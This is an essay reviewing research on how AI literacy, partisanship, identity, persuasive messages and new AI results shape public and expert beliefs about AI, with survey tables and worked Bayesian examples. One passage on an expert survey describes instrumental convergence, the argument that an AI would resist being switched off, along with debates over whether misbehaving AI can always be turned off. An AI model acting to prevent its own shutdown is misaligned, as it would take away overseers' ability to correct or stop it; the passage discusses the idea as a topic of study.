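Most people assume that those who understand AI are keener to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups to guess, and 64% to 74% of each group gave that answer. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would market AI products to customers who know more about AI.

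In most of the seven studies, people with higher *AI literacy* were less *receptive* to AI. The studies measured literacy mainly with multiple-choice tests of how AI works and where companies use it, and receptivity as people's inclination to use it. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then said how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the chatbot was on average 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or half a point lower for ten.

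Tully and colleagues think AI seems like magic to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to need human feelings or humour. People who know that a model predicts text from patterns feel less awe. A later study of 1,006 people supports this explanation. People with lower AI literacy preferred AI more for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, while people with higher literacy preferred it more for other tasks.

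One of the studies, with 1,000 participants, is especially relevant because it measured beliefs about AI separately from the wish to use it. The reported statistics imply these correlations with AI literacy:

| Measure | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|
| Thinking AI capable | 0.15 |
| Fear of AI's impact on humanity | −0.11 |
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |

People who knew more about AI thought it more capable and feared it less, but were slightly less eager to use it. Eagerness to use AI is therefore a poor proxy for beliefs about its capability or risk. All three correlations are weak, and knowledge of AI explains about 2% of the variance in how capable people think it is.

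Careless answers may account for part of the findings. In a study of 401 online workers, those with lower AI literacy reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Someone who clicks at random will fail a literacy test and also claim to use tools that most people have never opened. The result also fits poorly with NORC's finding that 78% of graduates use AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of people with no more than a high school education, though education and AI literacy are different things. Careless answers are less likely to explain the preference for AI in humanlike tasks, which appeared in several samples.

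None of these studies taught anyone about AI, so they can't show that lessons would change beliefs. Also, a test of how algorithms work doesn't measure familiarity with the arguments about AI safety.

### Do people with weaker models underestimate AI?

Someone who knows AI only from a free or outdated model might reasonably conclude that it can't do much. The evidence on this is indirect, because none of the surveys and experiments described here compares users of free models with users of frontier models.

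In Eom and colleagues' October 2025 survey of Americans, 53% said that AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 26% agreed that generative AI can tell true from false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. These low figures don't necessarily mean that people underestimate AI, since even the best models make mistakes and the researchers did not ask which models people had used.

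Other evidence suggests that people underestimate the *speed* of progress. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Weak models can't fully explain this, because the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress too.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use either a free model or a frontier model for their own work for a month. They could then ask everyone which of 30 tasks the best current model can complete, and check the answers by running the model on those tasks. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If weak models make people underestimate AI, the frontier group should be better at recognising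 the tasks that AI can do. If using a better model only makes people more enthusiastic, the frontier group should also be more likely to say that AI can do tasks at which it fails.

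## How can one tell whether beliefs follow evidence or identity?

Two groups can disagree about AI because their members have **seen different evidence**. A translator may have watched AI do her job, while a plumber has not. The groups may also **trust different sources**, so a report convinces one and not the other. Or they may be **protecting a group view**, accepting or rejecting evidence depending on whether it suits people like them. All three can produce the same gap in a poll, so the gap alone doesn't show which is responsible.

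There is too little data on views of AI to say how much of the gap between American parties comes from evidence and how much from identity. People change their answers when they hear an argument against their own view, but also when a pollster connects a policy with a president.

### Protecting the group's view

The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the theory of *cultural cognition*, the best-known account of how groups shape beliefs about danger. The theory places people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who think people should look after themselves without society's help or interference, to communitarians, who think society should take more responsibility for everyone's welfare. The other runs from egalitarians, who want more equality between groups that differ in race, sex, wealth or power, to hierarchists, who are comfortable with a ranked society. According to Kahan, people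 tend to see danger in activities their cultural group disapproves of and to doubt the danger of those it admires.

*Identity-protective reasoning* is judging evidence by whether it fits the views of one's own group. It can serve a person well. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but that voter could lose friends by disagreeing with the group.

In a well-known 2013 study, Kahan and three colleagues showed Americans a table of invented numbers. They described it to some as a trial of a skin cream and to others as crime figures from cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately than others. When the table was about handguns, their skill helped much more if the correct answer suited their politics.

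Cultural values also predict views of AI, as O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) found in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance*. Their spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults measured individualism, egalitarianism, general caution about risk, and scepticism about technology. The table shows how much of the variance in four opinions their model explained with and without these values. Both versions included age, sex, education, income and political orientation.

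| Opinion | With cultural values | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

These shares are much larger than the roughly 5% that party explains, but part of the result is nearly circular. The scale for scepticism about technology included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that has already partly answered a question about AI. The table also doesn't separate the contribution of Kahan's two values from that of the other two.

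Egalitarians are usually more wary of new technologies than other people are, but in this survey they expected more benefit from AI and tended to support its use, even in weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Alternatively, neither side of the cultural divide may have had a settled position on AI in 2021, so people had no group view to protect.

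Conservatives expected less benefit from AI and were less keen on its use, but they also showed less support for government regulation. Their view of regulation probably reflected their attitude to government more than their attitude to AI.

The same study looked for self-serving beliefs among 425 master's students, most of whom worked in technology. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. But they rated recommendation systems, which earn the industry a lot of money, 0.16 points lower than the public did. The researchers concluded that the students' background and values might explain their optimism better than professional interest does.

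### One report, two readers

People who trust different sources can come to hold different beliefs even when none of them is protecting an identity. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a particular kind of disaster. They both read a report in which an AI company warns that its own model behaved dangerously.

Ruth thinks a company would publish such a report 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. For her the report is four times likelier if the danger is real, a number called the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

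5/95 × 4 = 20/95

Odds of 20 to 95 are a probability of 20/115, or about 17%.

Omar takes the report for advertising. He thinks companies would publish frightening reports 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and he stays at 5%. He and Ruth both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they disagree about how companies behave.

If Ruth's friends mostly share her view of companies and Omar's friends share his, a pollster will find that one report drove the two groups apart, as identity-protective reasoning also predicts. But people who want to be accurate may dismiss evidence from a source they consider unreliable, so their failure to change their minds does not prove that they are defending a group. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection in 2019 about research on climate change.

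Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, distinguishes beliefs that follow evidence from those that follow identity by what determines the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives to new evidence. In motivated reasoning, a goal other than accuracy determines both that weight and the person's earlier beliefs. People can therefore seem to reject evidence just because it contradicts their earlier beliefs, when the goal causes both the beliefs and the rejection.

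Carl's friends all think AI danger is nonsense. He would normally believe the company, but he dismisses this report and stays at 5%, just as Omar does. A *reassuring* report from the same company would distinguish them. Assuming the company publishes either a warning or a reassurance, reassurance is four times likelier if the danger is not real, so Ruth should fall to about 1%. Omar should stay at 5%, while Carl would welcome the reassurance and lower his estimate.

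Carl's estimate can therefore only go down. That breaks Bayes' rule, because someone who knows the next report can only lower their estimate should have lowered it already. In real cases, though, researchers seldom know what each person thinks a company would have published in other circumstances, so they rely on rougher tests.

### Putting party labels on the same argument

Researchers can give everyone the same argument and randomly vary which party appears to support it, a signal called a *party cue*. If Democrats agree more when the cue is Democratic, the cause can't be that they saw different evidence. It could still be trust, because someone who shares a party's aims may reasonably take its leaders' word on an unfamiliar subject.

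Some experiments therefore also vary how much reason people have to defend their party. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four studies of political reasoning with 8,558 human participants. In one, on a 2007 energy law, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did. In another, on oil drilling and immigration, people moved toward their party's position only when the researchers described the parties as polarized. They also judged their own side's arguments to be stronger. Trust alone doesn't easily explain why conflict between the parties would make an argument seem better.

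Party cues may matter less outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that the cues in actual news stories barely changed people's views on policy. This may be because real stories usually contain more information about the policy than experimental texts do. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder did not.

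The closest thing to a party-cue test on AI is a poll about data centres, which Public First conducted for POLITICO in early 2026. Most voters were indifferent or mildly positive about having one nearby, according to E&E News' *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that their views "swing noticeably" when the question associates data centres with Donald Trump. This suggests that a political label can change support for AI infrastructure, but it doesn't show that the label changes people's estimates of AI's capability or danger.

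Toscano and Stone showed American voters statements about AI by well-known people without saying who had made them. Of these voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo's call for moral discernment among AI builders, 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man", and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Toscano and Stone did not include a second group who saw the names, which would have shown how much the speakers' identities affect agreement.

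Labels can also change how far people believe an AI system. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each spent three rounds discussing with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Omar would also trust a source less if he had heard it was biased, though the warning may have aroused party loyalty too. ChatGPT still kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect, so most of these people were not simply rejecting whatever came from the other side.

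Party cues about AI may have been weak so far because many voters don't know what their party thinks. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* found that at least half of Democrats and half of Republicans were unsure which party's approach to AI they preferred. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* quotes Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on Annenberg's survey, as saying that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". Voters also don't always follow their leaders. In three 2025 polls by the Institute for Family Studies, supporters of both parties strongly opposed the Republican leadership's attempts to block state AI laws.

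A good experiment would use a claim about AI that neither party has discussed. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes a similar approach with a new vaccine, in which some respondents read accurate information, some read misinformation, and others read misinformation followed by a correction. Since the vaccine is new, fewer people should already have adopted their party's position on it.

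### A politician without a party

The largest experiment on political talk about AI left out party labels. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, after preregistering their plan. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

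The optimistic politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined both messages. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and why, and whether they would sign a petition. The table shows, in percentage points, how each statement changed their answers compared with those of people who read none.

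| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene (64% with no statement) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign a petition (45% with no statement) | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

The statements mostly affected people who had disagreed with them beforehand. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement made concern about job losses more common mainly among those who had been optimistic. People protecting a group view would be expected to dismiss a message that contradicts it. The reactions of left-wing and right-wing respondents also didn't differ significantly.

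This is good evidence that opinions about AI and jobs were still flexible in late 2024, but weaker evidence against identity-protective reasoning, because the statements had no party label and people therefore had little to defend. The pattern may also be partly a ceiling effect, since people who already worry about job losses have little room to become more worried.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act and reduces polarisation. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing, but the pessimistic one did not. Polarisation here means choosing a strongly optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one, but it rose in some groups, including people over 65 and workers highly exposed to AI. Real politicians also have parties and opponents, and the experiments on oil drilling and immigration suggest that this matters. When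 the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is the registered plan for a smaller trial, which tests whether the identity people have in mind affects what they want done about AI. Under the plan, 600 to 800 people would reflect on their economic group, their cultural group, or neither. They would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems, and rate policies on inequality, retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial was due to end in November 2026, and its registration gives no results.

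Participants state their expectations about AI *before* they reflect on their identity, so the trial can show whether identity changes people's priorities but not whether it changes their beliefs about AI. The trial is also small, so it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how, say, two cultural groups react only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation, which would be very large for a few minutes of reflection. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that the groups react alike.

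### When leaders change their position

If voters follow their leaders, their beliefs should change after the leaders' positions do. Data centres are a rough test case. In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans in Wisconsin were "all but indistinguishable" in their views of them, according to Washington Examiner's *AI data centers spur anger across the political spectrum*, and majorities of both thought the costs outweighed the benefits. By July 2026, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*).

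The parties' leaders had taken clearer sides by then, but the two polls were taken in different places and used different questions. *Data centers are growing political* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll from early 2026 that gives a better clue. Among Trump voters who called themselves "MAGA Republicans", 55% supported a local data centre, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Harris voters. If Republican values in general made people favour data centres, Trump's other voters should also have been clearly more supportive than Harris voters. The pattern looks more like loyalty to Trump, although people who already agree with him are also more likely to call themselves MAGA Republicans.

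Views of individual companies show a similar pattern. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology, was only 1 point. A general liking for AI among Republicans would not explain why the two gaps differ so much. But the companies also behaved differently, so people may have been judging that conduct rather than copying party leaders.

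**The reversal of the party gap** between 2023 and 2026 is the most striking change. It counts against a lasting difference in outlook as the only cause, but it can't prove that voters copied their leaders, because government policy changed as well. Imagine a Democrat and a Republican who agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing serious harm if the government supervises it well and a 20% chance if it does so badly. Each thinks good supervision is 70% likely under their own party's president and 30% likely under the other's. Under their own president, their estimate of the risk is

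0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

and under the other party's it is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

A Democrat and a Republican may each trust the government to regulate AI only when their own party holds the presidency. When the presidency changes hands, one gains that trust and the other loses it, though neither has changed their mind about the technology or taken a cue about how dangerous it is. Pew Research Center found that trust in American regulation of AI differed by party in 2025.

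Beliefs about AI's capability would separate the two explanations better. A Democrat who loses faith in the government has a reason to expect more harm from AI, but no obvious reason to expect it to score higher on mathematics problems. If the parties' forecasts of those scores also reversed, party loyalty would become a much more plausible explanation. It would also help to know how quickly views change. Republicans whose worries faded within days of a speech, before any policy had changed, would probably be following the speaker. Pew asks its question only once a year, which is too infrequent to show this.

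### Do better-informed people disagree more?

If people disagreed only because some lacked information, groups should converge as their members learn more. But in 2012, Kahan and colleagues found that the gap between cultural groups on climate change was widest among people with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. Kahan takes this as a sign that people use their knowledge to defend their group.

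But Ruth and Omar would also move further apart if they read more. If both read a second, independent warning that Ruth finds as convincing as the first, her odds rise to 80 to 95, a probability of 46%, while Omar stays at 5%. The gap grows from 12 points to 41 because Ruth trusts companies' warnings and Omar doesn't.

Little research on AI addresses this directly. Battiston and colleagues found that knowing less about AI made no significant difference to how people reacted to the politician's statement, but their measure of knowledge was poor. Only 24% correctly chose "prediction techniques" from three descriptions of how chatbots work, fewer than the 33% expected from random guessing. The question was probably a better measure of a common misconception than of knowledge.

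In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study, cultural values affected students' support for AI in broadly the same directions as the public's. But the students distinguished more between uses, strongly supporting AI in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars while remaining wary of it in policing and weapons. People defending a side for or against AI would presumably answer more uniformly, so knowledge seems to have made these students more discriminating, at least in 2021, when few people had a side to defend.

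### Paying for accurate answers

Some people give their party's answer in a survey to show support for their side, without quite believing it. Paying for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they believe. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and three colleagues found that even modest payments substantially narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Payment would not necessarily change the answers of people who sincerely believe the party line, so any gap that remains could come from differences in evidence or trust, or from sincere identity-protective reasoning.

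None of the AI surveys described here compares paid and unpaid answers. Battiston and colleagues offered every respondent half a euro or half a dollar for correctly answering one randomly chosen factual question. LEAP rewards accurate forecasts but also has no unpaid comparison group. Researchers could offer half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans in an experiment money for accurate forecasts of AI test scores six months ahead, then check whether the party gap is smaller among those offered money. This method can't be used for policy preferences, because the question of whether the government *should* regulate AI has no correct answer to reward.

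## Do arguments and new AI results change minds?

A talk or a short text about AI can change people's answers the same day, especially among people new to the subject. Whether the change lasts is much less certain. New AI results have raised forecasters' expectations only modestly, although AI reached some of the levels they predicted years sooner than they expected. Americans' general concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since.

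### Two views among AI experts

AI experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is often also disagree about what an advanced AI would be like. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. Respondents who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

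Many respondents held a mixture of the two. Of the sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those answers are consistent if someone thinks, say, that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves serious work and that famous people exaggerate it.

Respondents who wanted AGI soon were also more confident that people could control AI. On a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8. A reliable way to turn AI off is a good reason to go ahead with AGI, but people who are eager for AGI may also find it easier to believe that AI can always be turned off.

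### Does familiarity cause concern?

One of the main arguments for expecting dangerous AI is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. An AI built to cure a disease and one built to sell shoes would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

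People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The difference was clearer for *scalable oversight*, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it.

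The concern may have come before the reading, though, and a handful of safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came through the fellowship that also funded the study. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics, which puts them roughly 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, those two gaps alone would produce a correlation of about

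−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.45 × 1.5) ≈ −0.18

even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's view. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

Field also tested whether arguments change experts' minds by randomly giving each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the magazine article.

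Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and a comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. Asking the same people twice makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a moderate effect. Some readers also gave specific reasons for remaining unconvinced. One compared Aschenbrenner's kind of extrapolation to assuming that transistors can keep shrinking forever, which is an objection to the argument and not necessarily a sign of defensiveness.

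A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after. Their average probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

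| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly how people who follow evidence should react. Someone who has heard an argument before has already taken it into account, so hearing it again should not change their estimate. This could also explain why some of Field's experts barely changed their views, though many of them did not know the arguments well. The fall among the Harvard experts means little because it comes from two people.

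Before the event, audience members who were familiar with AI risk gave similar estimates to those who were not. If reading about AI risk simply made people worried, the familiar group should have started with higher estimates. However, everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and newcomers who do that are probably more worried than other newcomers.

The study also had no comparison group and no follow-up poll a month later, and Soares was one of its two authors. After an hour with a persuasive speaker, people may give the answer they think he hopes for, even in an anonymous poll.

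### Experiments with messages

Worried people seek out worrying arguments, but experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. The largest such experiments on extinction tested the common complaint that talk of distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 Americans and Britons for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

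In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's potential to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as if about one reader in four had moved up a step. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's potential to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not recur in the third. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few odd results are to be expected. Respondents considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

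In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health problems raise concern more than extinction does. The team works for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have an interest in raising concern, but also in finding out correctly which messages raise it.

People change their opinions much more on subjects they have hardly considered. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a positive paragraph about AI and the environment, a negative one, or no text. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.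 The table shows how far each paragraph moved opinions, on scales from −100 to 100, compared with reading no text.

| Opinion | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | no clear change | −10.5 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | no clear change | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
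| I will use chatbots more | no clear change | −9.3 |

People who had read nothing averaged 8.5 on the first question. Reading one paragraph moved the average to about 29 in one group and −21 in the other, a gap of 50 points. Both texts also made readers feel less well informed about the subject than people who had read nothing, perhaps because they discovered a complication they hadn't known about.

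The negative text changed views of AI in general more than the positive one did, perhaps because the negative text was about AI in general and the positive one was mostly about buildings. Support for regulation moved less than a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment. Citing a scientist rather than a news report made almost no difference. Sources may still matter when they have a party or a product to defend, which neither of these did.

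A longer text can change some beliefs about AI without changing others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, including a warning that it may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers thought AI's effect on society was more negative and had less confidence that testing can make it safe. Their answers about whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other human experts did not change noticeably. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control over AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had just read.

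This part of the study had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the fall in confidence may come from that difference. The evidence of a change was strongest for the question about society, which was the same both times.

The wording of a text seems to matter less than its content. In the main part of the experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people neutral articles about AI. Half the versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and half used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The choice of words made little or no difference to readers' opinions within the session, although critics have long worried that humanlike descriptions mislead the public.

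Asking people to think about the future without telling them anything new may not change their views of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked some officials to think about children born in their community today. This had no significant effect on whether the officials expected AI to be good for the United States up to 2100.

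The main gap in this evidence is whether the effects last. These experiments measured opinions within a single session, and Brodeur and his co-authors leave that question to future research. The exception was the experiment with a fictitious politician's statements, which included a second survey about two months later. By then, its effects on policy preferences had vanished.

The effect of a single message can fade even though the news has a lasting influence, because the news repeats itself. Suppose a set of headlines raises a person's rating of catastrophic risk by 0.25 points and half of the effect wears off each week. If similar headlines appear every week, the rating will settle, just after each new set, at

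0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 points

above where it started, and it will fall back if the coverage stops. Real people probably get used to repeated warnings, so the true total could be smaller. An experiment that sends people articles for several months and then stops would measure both the build-up and the decay.

### American concern after ChatGPT

The largest change in American feelings about AI came soon after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Pew Research Center's sentiment question gives these national figures:

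| Feeling about more AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. The share with mixed feelings fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5, so most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before.

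New technology and new arguments reached the public at almost the same time. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a poll from that July in which 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence. We can't tell how many of them the statement persuaded, because no earlier poll used the same words. Most of the rise in concern probably came from what people heard about AI, but that could have been warnings of extinction, stories about cheating at school or demonstrations of what the chatbot could do.

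Since 2023, the share of respondents who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI systems have become far more capable. Views shifted in opposite directions among the young and the middle-aged, and among Democrats and Republicans, and these shifts partly cancelled out in the total. The question also doesn't measure how concerned people are, so someone who goes from slightly worried to terrified would answer "more concerned than excited" both times.

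Americans revised at least one forecast between 2024 and 2026. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, although overall concern about AI rose by only one point.

Pew's last survey was in June 2026, so it can't show any reaction to the results of the following months. YouGov's September poll found that fear of human extinction had risen a lot among liberals since 2023 but had not risen among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so news of it can't alone explain the difference unless they heard different news or interpreted it differently.

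### How forecasters revised their expectations

LEAP offers a better test of how people respond to new results, because the same panelists answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10, the top.

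Panelists gave a probability for each level, from which the Forecasting Research Institute calculated an average level for each group:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, for instance from electricity to agriculture. The rise is too large to be chance. After nine months of the same AI news, most participants had changed little, with 74% within one level of their first forecast. Another 15% had raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% had lowered theirs by more than one.

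The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Superforecasters may have moved most because they are better than most people at revising their forecasts when evidence arrives. They also started below the experts and had more room to rise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the public started lower still and barely moved. Perhaps the public had heard less about the new results, since most people don't follow AI for a living.

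What people consider most likely can change without showing in the average. The share of experts who gave their highest probability to AI being a technology of the century rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology like credit cards to one like electricity.

### Were the revisions too small?

Nobody can grade forecasts for 2040 yet, but forecasts of mathematics and programming results suggest that the panel expected too little from AI. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann proof came in November 2026.

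Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025 to the end of each year gives:

| Deadline | Median expert, AI solves or helps | Any solution at the historical rate |
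|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

Up to 2030, the median expert's forecast was almost what you would get by ignoring AI progress and assuming that AI would play a part in whatever human mathematicians solved next. The match may be a coincidence, and a rate based on a single solved problem is very uncertain. Superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers.

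Some forecasts were low mostly because of the prize rules. The prize committee waits at least two years after publication before it pays, and many forecasters thought this ruled out 2027 and perhaps 2030 whatever AI achieved. Others argued that the problems demand "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the current kind of AI. The November proof is strong evidence against this second argument but hardly any against the first.

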